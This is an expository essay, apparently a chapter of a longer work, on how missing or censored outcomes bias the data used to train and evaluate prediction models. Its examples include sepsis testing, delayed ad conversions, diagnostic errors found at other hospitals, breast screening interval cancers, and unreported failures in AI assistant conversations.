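In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) study a similar problem in diagnostic testing. They use the term *disparate censorship* for doctors testing some groups of patients at different rates from others. The harm arises when developers also label untested patients as healthy. For many models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, developers count a patient as having sepsis only if certain laboratory tests are on record, so untested patients are labeled as not having it.

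If the test is perfectly accurate, the recorded rate of illness is the true rate multiplied by the chance of being tested, the same product as before. But the hospital knows which patients it tested, so it can distinguish a negative result from no result, and it can estimate from its records how likely each kind of patient was to be tested. By contrast, a silent discharge could be either a success or an uncaptured error, and the hospital's records don't show which.

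A perfect test also reveals health as readily as illness, so c and s are equal if x includes everything that links the illness to the doctors' choice of whom to test. In that case, dropping the untested patients would be harmless. It might not be if the doctors acted on something outside x, as the judge did after noticing the relative in the courtroom.

Chang and colleagues found that unequal testing does not make a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in another if the groups have the same characteristics and the same risks. The model cannot tell such groups apart, so it makes the same mistakes in both. Similarly, if x contained no clue to a patient's group in the two-group example, the model would learn the average recorded rate, 3.3%, for everybody. That happens to be just above the limit, so the hospital would admit all 2,000 patients and miss no one.

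Where the groups did differ in risk, the effect of undertesting depended on which group doctors undertested. In simulations, Chang and colleagues gradually raised the risk threshold for testing one group while the other remained fully tested. The difference in AUC between the groups stayed at or below 0.01 when the low-risk group was undertested, but grew as the threshold rose when the high-risk group was. The high-risk group contained most of the illness, so undertesting it put many more wrong labels into the training data.

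Chang and colleagues also looked for unequal testing in records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covering 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Rates differed significantly for several common tests, including blood cultures and chest X-rays, and Black patients were less likely to get each of them. The comparison did not match patients by risk, so, as they acknowledge, it does not prove that doctors undertested Black patients. But blood cultures are part of some definitions of sepsis, so a model trained on these records could learn the difference in testing as a difference in illness.

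Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, compared counting untested patients as healthy with dropping them, and added their own method. The method first trains one model on tested patients to predict illness and another on all patients to predict who gets a test. It then gives each untested patient the first model's risk estimate as a provisional label. Next, it retrains the illness model to fit these labels and to make its predicted risk, multiplied by the predicted chance of a test, fit the recorded label. It repeats these steps until the predictions settle.

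In one simulation, doctors tested a quarter of the patients. One group had half the other's rate of illness but was twice as likely to get a test. Chang and Wiens simulated several relationships between patients' characteristics and illness, and measured each model's AUC against the true illness:

| Training method | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Label untested patients healthy | 0.657 |
| Drop untested patients | 0.815 |
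| Chang and Wiens's method | 0.787 |

Dropping the untested patients had the best median, as expected in a simulation where c equals s. But in its worst run its AUC was 0.623, compared with 0.768 for the new method. When doctors test by a sharp rule, almost no patients of some kinds are tested, so a model trained only on tested patients has to extrapolate to them. Among models with similar AUCs, those trained with the new method also tended to have more even accuracy across the two groups, except among the very best models, where the two approaches were about equal.

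The second experiment used real records of 5,301 patients, about 90% of whom had received a blood culture. Chang and Wiens treated the recorded sepsis diagnoses as true and then hid many of them according to simulated testing rules. In the main comparison, their method had a median AUC of 0.620, higher than the model trained only on tested patients. A model trained on all the true labels reached only 0.633, so the task was hard even with no labels hidden.

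The method needs a model of who gets tested, which developers can train because the hospital records every test. They can't apply the method directly to errors found at other hospitals, because they would need a model of which errors get captured, and training it would require a sample that included uncaptured errors.

### Positive and unlabelled examples

*Positive-unlabelled learning*, which the 2018 survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* covers, would treat the hospital's recorded errors as labelled positives and its silent discharges as unlabelled. Its methods start from the same product, p × c, but try to recover p from it.

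The data determine only the product of the true rate and the capture probability. Group B's recorded rate of 3% could come from a true rate of 6% and a capture probability of 0.5, from 30% and 0.1, or from 3% and perfect capture. Three hospitals with these combinations would produce identical training data. The developer needs an assumption or information from elsewhere to choose between the combinations.

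Many methods assume the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, which means that c is constant. Suppose the developer learned from an audit that the hospital had captured 66 of the 100 errors across both groups, and divided each learned risk by 0.66. The estimates would be 5.5% for A and 4.5% for B. They imply the right total of 100 errors, and both are above 3.2%, so the hospital would now admit everyone. But the estimates still wrongly rank A above B, so if the hospital had beds for only one group, it would choose A.

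Other methods let c vary with x, but they need some assumption about how it varies. Chang and Wiens compared one of these with their own method, and it had a lower median AUC in both experiments. They say it did worse because it ignores reliable negatives, the patients who were tested and found to be healthy. This would matter less to a hospital that rarely confirms a success, because it would have few reliable negatives.

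### Outcomes that are only late

Advertisers also have to decide how to interpret the absence of a purchase. An advertising system predicts whether someone who clicks on an advertisement will go on to buy the product, known as a conversion. *Display advertising* (2017) reports that the wait can last from a few milliseconds to months. If the system retrains on yesterday's clicks and labels everyone who has not yet bought as a non-buyer, many of the labels will be wrong.

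In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), Olivier Chapelle added a second model that predicts the delay between a click and a conversion. The system gives silence more weight as time passes. It discards a case when it is too early to tell, and treats the silence as a real negative once the time since the click exceeds the predicted delay.

Chapelle's model assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution. With an average delay of D days, the share of eventual purchases that have arrived by day t is then

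c(t) = 1 − e^(−t/D).

If the delay between click and purchase follows an exponential distribution with an average of five days, 63% of purchases have arrived by day five and 99.8% by day thirty. Suppose that 10% of people who click eventually buy. By Bayes' rule, someone who has not bought after one day still has an 8.3% chance of buying, and after thirty days about a 0.03% chance. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018) point out that real delays need not follow this distribution. If they have a longer tail, the model will treat some eventual buyers as non-buyers too soon.

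A simpler solution is to wait for a fixed period before assigning a label. This catches most purchases but still mislabels those that arrive after the period ends, as *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) notes. Waiting also means training on older data. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes how some systems avoid the wait by recording each click as a negative at once and adding a positive copy if the purchase arrives.

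The extra copies distort the learned rate, but developers can correct it. If 10 of 100 people buy, the training data end up with 100 negatives and 10 positives, and the model learns a rate of 10/110, or 9.1%. Converting that probability into odds gives 10/100, which is the true rate of 10%. This works because every purchase eventually produces its positive copy.

An error discovered at another hospital may never produce a report. In group B, c(t) would level off at 0.5 instead of 1, however long the hospital waited. Suppose reports of the 30 errors it does hear about take five days on average to arrive. By day 30, almost all of these reports have arrived. A delay model fitted to them would treat the wait as long enough and label the remaining 970 discharges as successes with high confidence, but 30 of those discharges (3.1%) are errors. In group A, only 4 of the 964 silent discharges (about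 0.4%) are errors, so silence after the same wait is much stronger evidence of success.

### How people fill in missing outcomes

People who get feedback on only some of their decisions can make similar mistakes. Einhorn and Hogarth's *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981) summarises their 1978 model of how people can stay confident in poor judgement. An employer sees how the people he hires perform but rarely learns how those he rejected would have done. If 80% of all applicants would do the job well, an employer who hired at random would see four of every five hires succeed. He might attribute this to his skill at choosing people, never seeing that 80% of those he rejected would have succeeded too.

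A decision can also help cause the outcome that seems to confirm it. Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. If good service increases tips, these customers will tip more even if his guesses are worthless. He could test his guesses by giving poor service to some of them and good service to some customers he expects to tip badly, but if his guesses are right, this will cost him money.

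In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) studied what people assume about outcomes they never see by giving participants feedback on only some of their decisions. They found that what participants stored in memory was partly reconstructed from their general knowledge of the task. According to Ghaffarzadegan, in *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning*, participants underestimated how common positive cases were, and Elwin and colleagues argued that participants had assumed their negative decisions were correct when they received no feedback on them.

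Ghaffarzadegan simulated how this assumption could affect decisions over time. The simulated decision-maker accepts cases that score above a threshold, which it raises after a bad acceptance and lowers after a wrongful rejection. With feedback on every decision, the threshold settles near the best value. If feedback follows only acceptances, and the decision-maker treats every rejection as correct, nothing lowers the threshold. Bad acceptances still raise it, so the decision-maker ends up accepting too few cases. By the same logic, a doctor who sees every unnecessary admission but few of the emergencies she sent home would gradually admit fewer patients.

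In Elwin and colleagues' experiment, though, selective feedback did not impair performance, contrary to a common concern. A person whose judgement is already fairly good will be right about most of the outcomes she fills in, so filling them in may do little damage. *Living and Learning*, however, describes two experiments in which people played recruiters, and argues that people's beliefs follow the cases they have seen, without adjusting for how their own decisions selected those cases.

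*What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* tested the 2007 explanation in three further experiments. The results supported the idea that people fill in a missing outcome with the one they think most likely. For a common error, that could sometimes mean recording a failure. But even in group B, 94% of discharges are successes, so a doctor who filled in the most likely outcome would record a success for every patient they heard nothing more about.

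## Medical errors that surface at another hospital

The most complete figures on how many outcomes a single hospital misses come from emergency departments. *Revisit rates and associated costs after an emergency department encounter* (Duseja et al., 2015) used linked records from six US states to count returns to any hospital. It found that 8.2% of patients returned within three days, and that 32% of those returns were to a different institution. A hospital that searched only its own records would report a return rate of about 5.6% and count the other 26 of every 1,000 patients as successes.

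The data covered 58 million patients discharged between 2006 and 2010, according to NEJM Clinician. Many of the early returns were serious, since hospitals admitted 37% of the patients who returned within a day. If the six-state rate held in Shanghai, the model trained there on 72-hour returns to a single hospital would have been trained on wrong labels for nearly a third of the patients who returned to any hospital.

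Shy, Loo and colleagues (2018), in *Bouncing Back Elsewhere*, found a lower share using a health information exchange, a network through which 31 hospitals share records. Of about 949,000 returns within 72 hours, 11% were to a different hospital. The true share was probably higher, because the exchange missed returns to hospitals outside the network.

Patients who go elsewhere may also do worse. Lin, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Outcomes after readmission at the index or nonindex hospital*, examined people who had survived a heart attack with cardiogenic shock, in which the heart can't pump enough blood. Of the 28,028 who had an unplanned readmission within 30 days, 26% went to a different hospital. Of those patients, 9.4% died, compared with 7.3% of those who returned to the first hospital, and a difference remained after adjustment for other illnesses and earlier treatment. A hospital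 that assumed the same death rate for patients readmitted elsewhere as for those who returned would therefore underestimate the deaths it had missed.

Some patients are more likely than others to go elsewhere. In Shy and colleagues' data, the odds that a return was to a different hospital were 27% higher for men and 45% lower for patients aged 65 or over. They were 73% higher if the first hospital had many other emergency departments nearby. Such differences in the share of returns that the first hospital sees can reverse a model's ranking of two groups.

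If few patients go elsewhere, hospitals differ only modestly in the share of returns they see. Suppose 10% of returns go elsewhere when a hospital has few neighbours. Raising the odds by 73% brings that share to 16% for a hospital with many neighbours. The hospital with few neighbours then sees 90% of its returns and the other sees 84%, a ratio of 1.07, so a model trained on both would misrank only patients whose true risks differ by less than 7%. In the two-group example, misranking required a ratio above 1.5.

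Hospitals themselves are easier to misrank. Shy and colleagues found that the odds of a return going elsewhere were 90% lower at hospitals with many same-site returns. This is partly arithmetic, since more same-site returns leave a smaller share going elsewhere. But a low same-site return rate can also be a sign that patients are going to other hospitals instead of coming back. A developer who pooled records from several hospitals could therefore treat the one that lost the most patients as the safest.

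Sometimes a whole case is missing from the data, along with its outcome. *Assessment of Completeness of Hospital Readmission Rates* (Kim, Makineni and colleagues, 2020) compared the figures that private Medicare insurers report for quality ratings with the insurers' own records of care. Of 1,175,341 hospital admissions, 14% did not appear in the reported data. The readmission rate was 23.6% for these and 11.5% for the rest, so the insurers had reported only 75% of the admissions that were followed by a readmission, compared with 88% of those that were not.

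The missing admissions leave no blanks in the reported data for a developer to notice. The data also favoured the insurers with the largest gaps. Among 109 insurance contracts missing more than a fifth of their admissions, 58 gained at least one star on the readmission measure, which feeds into ratings that determine $6 billion a year in bonuses. Kim and colleagues do not claim that anyone left cases out on purpose.

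### Returns that reveal no error

Even a hospital that knew about every return would still have to work out which ones resulted from errors, because illnesses can get worse after reasonable decisions and some patients come back because they can't get an appointment anywhere else. EMOttawa Blog, an emergency medicine education site, describes a programme in Ontario that requires large emergency departments to review patients who return and need admission. In its first three years, reviewers examined 12,852 cases and found an adverse event or a quality problem in 23.4%. The share was 45.1% in a smaller set of cases with a suspicious sequence of events, such as a heart attack within a week of a visit for chest pain.

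Stricter definitions give lower figures. In *Returns After Discharge From the Emergency Department Observation Unit*, physicians who reviewed returns to one unit judged 64.6% to be related to the first visit but only 4.5% to be potentially avoidable. In *Incidence of Avoidable 30-Day Readmissions Following Hospitalization for Community-Acquired Pneumonia in France*, Boussat, Cazzorla and colleagues (2022) classed 15 of 108 unplanned readmissions (13.9%) as avoidable.

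Four of the French reviewers read each patient's records, and all four agreed in only 51 of the 108 cases, 50 of which they judged "not avoidable". The study estimated that individual reviewers recognised between 20% and 99% of the avoidable readmissions, so a training label based on one reviewer would depend heavily on which doctor read the chart.

A developer who labels every return an error therefore replaces one kind of wrong label with another. Suppose 82 of 1,000 discharged patients return and ten of those returns reflect a mistake. The training data would label 72 correct discharges as errors, and the model would mostly learn which patients tend to come back. If the hospital then admitted all of those patients, most would take up beds they didn't need. For this reason, Ontario's guidance warns hospitals against using return rates as targets.

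### Pairing a symptom with a later disease

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *First of its kind system spots and measures diagnostic errors* describes Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE), a method developed by a team led by the neurologist David Newman-Toker. SPADE looks for cases where a disease is diagnosed soon after a doctor attributed one of its symptoms to something harmless. It is a form of *outcome linkage*, the joining of a decision to later records held by other institutions, insurers or registries.

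The standard symptom-disease pair is dizziness and stroke. Dizziness usually comes from the inner ear, but stroke accounts for 3.2% to 5.5% of emergency visits for acute dizziness and vertigo, according to *Diagnostic challenges in posterior circulation ischemic stroke*. A small stroke can cause dizziness with few other symptoms, and a larger one may follow within days.

Researchers can also start from a disease and look back for missed diagnoses. In *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues (2014) started with 187,188 stroke admissions in nine US states and searched for emergency visits in the previous 30 days that had ended in discharge. In 23,809 cases, or 12.7%, the patient had gone home with a diagnosis unrelated to the brain's blood vessels. That is an upper limit for misses of this kind, because some of these patients will have visited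 for an unrelated reason. The researchers counted 2,243 cases, or 1.2%, as probable misses because the diagnosis was a harmless form of dizziness or headache.

Two comparisons helped to separate misses from coincidence. Before a stroke, discharges for dizziness were 2.4 times as common as among emergency patients in general, and discharges for headache 1.9 times. Discharges for back or abdominal pain, which stroke rarely causes, were less common than expected. The timing differed too. Visits for dizziness and headache bunched in the last few days before the stroke, while visits for back and abdominal pain were spread evenly over the 30 days. Visits with many other diagnoses also bunched, so the 1.2% probably leaves out a good number of real misses. (For spinal abscess, back pain would be the suspicious symptom and could not serve as the comparison.)

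Researchers can also start with the symptom and count later diagnoses. Suppose 100,000 patients go home with a diagnosis of harmless dizziness. Hospitals admit 300 of them with a stroke in the first 30 days and 100 in each later 30-day period. The later figure is the background rate for such patients, so the other 200 early strokes were probably related to the dizziness. If the same patients have no early excess of heart attacks, general ill health is unlikely to explain the extra strokes.

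Looking forward from discharges is more useful for retraining because it gives the share of discharges that were harmful mistakes, here 0.2%, and the true error rate p(x) in the earlier formula is also a share of discharges. Looking back from strokes instead gives the share of strokes that doctors had missed.

#### Newer figures

*Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (Lin, Burke and colleagues, 2025) applied the backward method to 302,837 admissions of Medicare patients aged 65 and over for ten dangerous conditions. Medicare's payment records cover visits to any hospital, so the researchers could count an earlier discharge wherever it took place. To estimate how many of these discharges were coincidental, they picked a random date for each patient in a group in similar health and checked how many had gone home from an emergency department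 shortly before that date.

| Condition and period before admission | Earlier emergency discharge | Background rate | Excess | Excess as a share of earlier discharges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten conditions, 9 days | 4.5% | 1.2% | 3.2% | 71% |
| Spinal abscess, 9 days | 17.0% | 1.4% | 15.6% | 92% |
| Stroke, 30 days | 9.7% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 59% |

Spinal abscess had the highest excess of the ten conditions. The Californian figure of 71% is higher than 17% because it counts visits to any doctor over 30 days, not just emergency visits over nine days.

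Longer periods include more coincidences, as the last column suggests. A developer could use that column to weight labels. An emergency discharge up to nine days before an admission for spinal abscess would count as a miss with 92% probability, and one up to 30 days before a stroke with 59%. These are averages, though, and billing data can't show which visits were coincidences.

In the same data, patients with an earlier discharge were slightly more likely overall to die within 30 days of admission (15.7% against 14.9%). But among patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), 25.3% of those with an earlier discharge died, against 36.3% of those without one. A likely reason is that doctors send home the patients with the mildest bleeding. A model trained only on deaths after admission could wrongly predict that discharging these patients protects them.

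Lin, Burke and colleagues call their cases "potential" errors because they had no charts to check. Confirmed misdiagnoses are harder to find. *Vestibular syndromes, diagnosis and diagnostic errors in patients with dizziness* compared the emergency diagnoses of 662 dizzy patients with their diagnoses at a later follow-up. Among patients whose dizziness had a known cause, 18.0% of the emergency diagnoses were wrong. Many of these errors were confusions between less dangerous conditions, but at least six patients had an unrecognised stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief blockage that can precede a stroke). The follow-up did not depend on patients getting worse and coming back, which helps to explain why the error rate was so much higher than in the billing studies.

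#### What one hospital would see

SPADE counts only errors that lead to a recorded illness. Its developers note that fewer than one in five people with a minor stroke or a transient ischaemic attack have a major stroke within 90 days, so there are probably at least five missed diagnoses for each one the method can detect. They also recommend using regional or insurance data that include visits outside the hospital's network. They report that 37% of the misdiagnosed patients in a regional study of missed subarachnoid haemorrhage went to a different hospital for their next visit.

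These two figures give a rough estimate of the capture probability. If one in five missed minor strokes leads to a major stroke, and 37% of those patients go elsewhere, a hospital that relies on its own readmissions would learn of about 13% of its misses, or one in eight. This estimate is only an illustration, because the 37% comes from a different kind of bleeding stroke. It is lower than the one in six in the earlier six-step example, and it assumes that nothing goes wrong after the patient comes back.

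Differences between groups also matter more when a higher share of patients go elsewhere. If the share is 37% at a hospital with few neighbours, raising the odds by 73% brings it to 50% at a hospital with many. The ratio of their capture probabilities is then 1.27, compared with 1.07 when the share at the hospital with few neighbours was only 10%. A ratio of 1.27 can reverse the ranking of groups with moderately different risks, but still not that of the two groups in the earlier example.

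SPADE's developers argue that a hospital without outside data can still track whether its error rate is rising or falling, because the share of errors it misses should stay about the same. This assumption is reasonable for doctors whose habits change slowly, but less safe for a model that the hospital retrains every quarter, because a new version may send home different patients. If it discharged more people who live far away, recorded errors could fall while actual errors rose.

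The method also needs data from many visits. Its developers suggest at least 50 to 100 harmful events, which at typical rates means 5,000 to 50,000 visits. Lin, Burke and colleagues had data on a fifth of all traditional Medicare patients over four years and found only 67 spinal abscess admissions that followed an earlier discharge. A single hospital would see so few of these cases that it could hardly evaluate its own model on them, let alone retrain it.

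To get labels for individual patients, hospitals usually combine an automated search with human review. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the prevailing approach and notes that chart review is still used mainly in research because it takes time and clinical skill. AI can do some of the searching, but *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* reports that current tools flag many charts that contain no lapse in care. It proposes adding a SPADE-style check that the first visit's symptoms could plausibly have come from the later disease.

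### Following patients whom nobody tested

Later records can also help with selective labels, when doctors never ordered the test that would have revealed an illness. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a large US hospital. They trained a model on two thirds of the data to predict the results of tests for a blocked heart artery, then used it to identify untested patients in the remaining third who seemed to be at high risk.

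The doctors had information that the model lacked, so a high predicted risk did not prove them wrong. Some patients had an ECG, which the main model did not use. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added it, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of these patients, including all of the highest-risk untested ones. So they looked at what happened to the untested patients over the next 30 days, instead of filling in the missing test results with predictions.

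The reasoning uses a simple equation. Let b be the share of an untested group who have a blockage, μ the rate of serious heart events among people without one, and ζ the amount that an untreated blockage adds to a person's risk. Then

rate of later events = μ + ζb.

If μ is 1% and ζ is 40 percentage points, a group in which 3% have a later event must include about 5% with a blockage. If testing is worthwhile whenever more than 2% have one, doctors should have tested this group. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

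Among the high-risk untested patients, the rate of events was above the thresholds at which clinical guidelines recommend action, and a third of the events were fatal. Many of these patients had not even had an ECG, a cheap and harmless test that doctors would normally order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. This suggests that doctors did not suspect heart trouble in those patients, though they might have judged some of the high-risk patients too frail for invasive treatment.

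A natural experiment supported this interpretation. Some shifts tested more patients than others, and patients did not choose their shift. Arriving during a shift that tested more did not change patients' health on average, but for patients with a high predicted risk, it reduced heart attacks and arrhythmias over the next year by 41.9% and deaths by 34.7%.

In a later study by Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, models trained on tested patients ranked untested patients worse than chance. The two results need not conflict, because these models used only the ECG, whereas the earlier model drew on much more of what doctors had recorded. Both studies relied on data about what later happened to untested patients. If a heart attack never reached the researchers' data, the untested patient would look safe and the doctors' decision not to test would look right.

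### Cancers found between screenings

Breast screening programmes routinely search for their own misses. An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. A woman who finds a lump usually goes to her own doctor, so the screening clinic needs another way to learn of the cancer. Te Whatu Ora's *Interval Cancers in BreastScreen Aotearoa 1999–2007* describes how New Zealand's programme matches the national health number of every woman it has screened against the national cancer registry, so it can find cancers diagnosed at any hospital.

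Some interval cancers were absent or not visible at the screening. Radiologists can re-examine the earlier mammogram to judge which ones someone should have spotted. But the count of interval cancers comes from a complete list of cancers, so it does not depend on a patient returning or a surgeon deciding to report a colleague.

The Swedish MASAI trial used interval cancers to test AI-supported breast screening. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk to determine whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The interval cancer counts come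 from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and the detection rates come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

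Without a search for interval cancers, neither group would have had a single known miss, and both sensitivities would have come out at 100%.

The trial tested whether AI support was not much worse, defined as an interval cancer rate no more than 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI support therefore passed the test, but the reduction could be due to chance.

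The higher sensitivity is stronger evidence, although most of the increase comes from finding more cancers at screening. The rates in the table imply about 340 detected cancers with AI and 265 without. Finding those 75 extra cancers would have raised sensitivity to about 79% even if the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93. Some of the 75 might have surfaced in later years, and others might never have caused trouble. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

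Improving a model on the cancers that radiologists already detect may do little for the ones they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a commercial system that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, up from 87.1%. It gave the top score to 44.5% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, compared with 45.0% for the older version. The older version may already have flagged most of the interval cancers that were visible, or the developer may have had too few examples of the ones it didn't flag. Either way, a developer who tested only on screen-detected cancers would have seen a clear improvement.

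Complete outcomes take a long time to collect. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. The trial used the older of the two versions. A developer that relied on such results to guide its updates would be learning about a model it had already replaced.

### When records fail to match

Record linkage also produces false successes. If a hospital's software fails to match a patient to the record of his operation at another hospital, the search returns nothing, just as it does for a patient who stayed well.

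New Zealand can match patient records on a single national number. Without one, software has to compare names, birth dates and addresses, and it may fail more often for people who move frequently or whose names have several spellings. Suppose the hospital in the two-group example searches a regional database for the errors it missed and finds 80% of them in group A but only 20% in group B. The capture probability rises from 0.9 to 0.98 in A and from 0.5 to 0.6 in B, and the learned risks become 3.9% and 3.6%. The model's estimates are now closer to the true risks for both groups, but it still ranks B as safer.

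The linkage would need to find only slightly more than 31% of B's lost errors for the model to rank the groups correctly, even with 80% in group A. A hospital that can't improve its matching for everyone would do best to focus on the patients it most often loses track of.

False matches can do as much damage, because successes far outnumber errors. If the software attached another patient's emergency operation to 1% of successful discharges, it would add about nine false errors for every 1,000 patients in group B, on top of the 60 real ones. Stricter matching rules reduce false matches but miss more true ones.

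Some outcomes never appear in hospital records. Newman-Toker and colleagues could not count patients who died of a stroke at home after discharge. In a training set built from hospital admissions alone, such a death would look like a success. Lin, Burke and colleagues could include deaths outside hospital in their mortality figures because Medicare's data include death records, but they still identified potential errors by starting from hospital admissions.

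Privacy law limits who can link patients' records across hospitals. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, allows but does not require two hospitals that have both treated a patient to share relevant records to assess the quality of care. An outside developer often receives data only after the hospital has removed names, exact dates and other identifying details, which the developer would need to find the same patient elsewhere. The institutions can still make linking possible by replacing each patient's number with a scrambled code that is the same at every institution before sharing data, but someone has to set up and pay for the arrangement.

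### What regulators require

A hospital that learns of an error may not tell the developer, or may not realise the model was at fault. Sánchez describes a sepsis model already in clinical use that had an AUC of only 0.63 when outside researchers tested it. The hospital had not discovered through routine use how poorly the model's predictions matched patients' actual risks.

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device, including software that counts as one, must report a death or serious injury to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that the device may have caused or contributed to it. The manufacturer must also seek further details, for instance from whoever reported the event. Hospitals must report such deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. Both reporting duties begin only when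 someone learns of an event and suspects the device. The FDA can order a manufacturer to study certain higher-risk devices after release, and such a study could follow patients to other hospitals, but no general rule requires that follow-up.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires more initiative from manufacturers, who must collect data on a device's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime. It lists registers as one possible source. But manufacturers draw up their own monitoring plans, and the regulation does not explicitly require those plans to trace patients to other institutions. The EU's AI Act contains a similar duty for high-risk systems, but as of late 2026 it did not yet apply to AI classed as high-risk because it is a medical device.

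The case of the man with back pain could therefore go unreported under either system without anyone breaking a rule. The surgeon has no reason to think that software advised the discharge, and the first hospital doesn't know about the abscess, so the reporting period never starts.

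## Failures that users do not report before they leave

A hospital can telephone a patient after he leaves, but the developer of an AI assistant often can't contact a user to find out whether an answer was wrong. The user reads the answer and acts on it somewhere the developer can't see, and no registry or insurer records the outcome. The developer has only the transcript, ratings from a small minority of users and a log of actions such as copying the answer.

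In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) estimated how many failed AI conversations are *invisible failures*, in which the user gives no overt sign that anything went wrong. They studied 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats by people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for the public release of their transcripts. They found failures in 63% of the conversations. Of these failures, 79% were invisible, 12% were visible, and 9% were mixed, meaning the user reacted to some problems and missed others. A developer who searched only for complaints and corrections would catch 12% of the failures, or 21% if the mixed cases count.

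AI models labelled the conversations, because checking a single transcript by hand can take a lot of research. Three models first marked each conversation for 63 signals, such as a factual error by the assistant or frustration from the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then used a summary of these signals, without the transcript, to decide whether the conversation had failed. On a test set of 10,000 conversations, GPT-5.4 reached the same verdict from the same summaries 94% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was 0.84.

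The shared summaries explain part of that agreement. When the two models worked from the transcripts alone, kappa fell to 0.62, and it was only 0.49 on whether a conversation contained a factual error. Two models can also agree and both be wrong. The researchers read transcripts when they designed the categories, but the agreement figures only compare the two models with each other. Nobody asked the users, who knew what they had wanted, whether the models were right.

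The 79% also depends on how many conversations were short. In 63% of all conversations, the user sent only one message. Someone who leaves after the first answer cannot object to it, so almost any failure in such a conversation will be invisible. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. That figure is a better guide to how often people let a failure pass when they could respond, although people who keep talking may also be more inclined to complain.

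The WildChat answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, now very old models. Potts and Sudhof therefore had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the messages from 2,000 single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The real improvement may be smaller, because Opus 4.6 judged all the answers, including its own, and could easily miss mistakes it was prone to make itself. The finding that most remaining failures were invisible is weak evidence about users, since no user saw the new answers.

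### Experienced users complain more

In a follow-up paper, *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) compared users by their skill with AI. They sampled 1,000 conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025 and had a model rate each user's fluency from the transcript. They then set aside two large groups of near-identical conversations, leaving 20,969.

| | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
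|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of failures that were invisible | 85.6% | 22.1% |
| Share of failures that were visible | 12% | 59% |
| Visible failures per 100 conversations | 2.9 | 37.8 |
| Invisible failures per 100 conversations | 20.5 | 14.1 |

The last two rows follow from the others. Fluent users had more failures partly because they set harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent. Their conversations were 2.7 times as likely to fail, but about 13 times as likely to contain a visible failure and no worse hidden one. A developer who trained on complaints would correctly conclude that fluent users had more failures, because the capture probability rises with the failure rate. But nearly all the training examples of failure would come from fluent users, and the assistant would seem to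 serve the least fluent almost perfectly.

The comparison is partly circular. The model that rated fluency counted refining and questioning the assistant's answers as signs of skill, and passive acceptance as a sign of low skill. People who objected to a bad answer were therefore more likely to be rated fluent. The figures show that complaints come mostly from people who engage with the answers. They are weaker evidence that teaching beginners about AI would make them complain.

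### Why a user says nothing

A user may notice a failure and say nothing, like a programmer who sees that the suggested code won't run and tries another tool. Other users don't notice the failure. In a common pattern that Potts and Sudhof call the "confidence trap", the assistant gives a wrong answer with complete certainty and the user accepts it. Their definition of an invisible failure covers users who "did not catch it or react to it", so the 79% figure combines both cases.

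How to recover a missing outcome depends on whether the user noticed the failure. The programmer knows that the code failed, so a short question or a record of what he did next might reveal it. The user who believed a wrong answer would confidently report success, so finding that failure takes a person or model that knows the right answer.

In the most common pattern in the study, the "walkaway", the conversation stops with the user's goal apparently unmet. The user may have given up, or may have got enough from an imperfect answer and left satisfied, and it is hard to tell which from the transcript. If the annotators often mistook satisfied users for disappointed ones, the 63% failure rate is too high.

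No one can notice some failures at the time. Suppose the man with back pain had described it to an AI assistant before he had any other symptoms, and had thanked the assistant when it suggested rest and painkillers. A doctor reading the transcript that evening might approve of the advice, and an AI annotator would probably mark the conversation as a success. The conversation would then be missing from both the 63% and the 79%. Only later information about his health could change the label.

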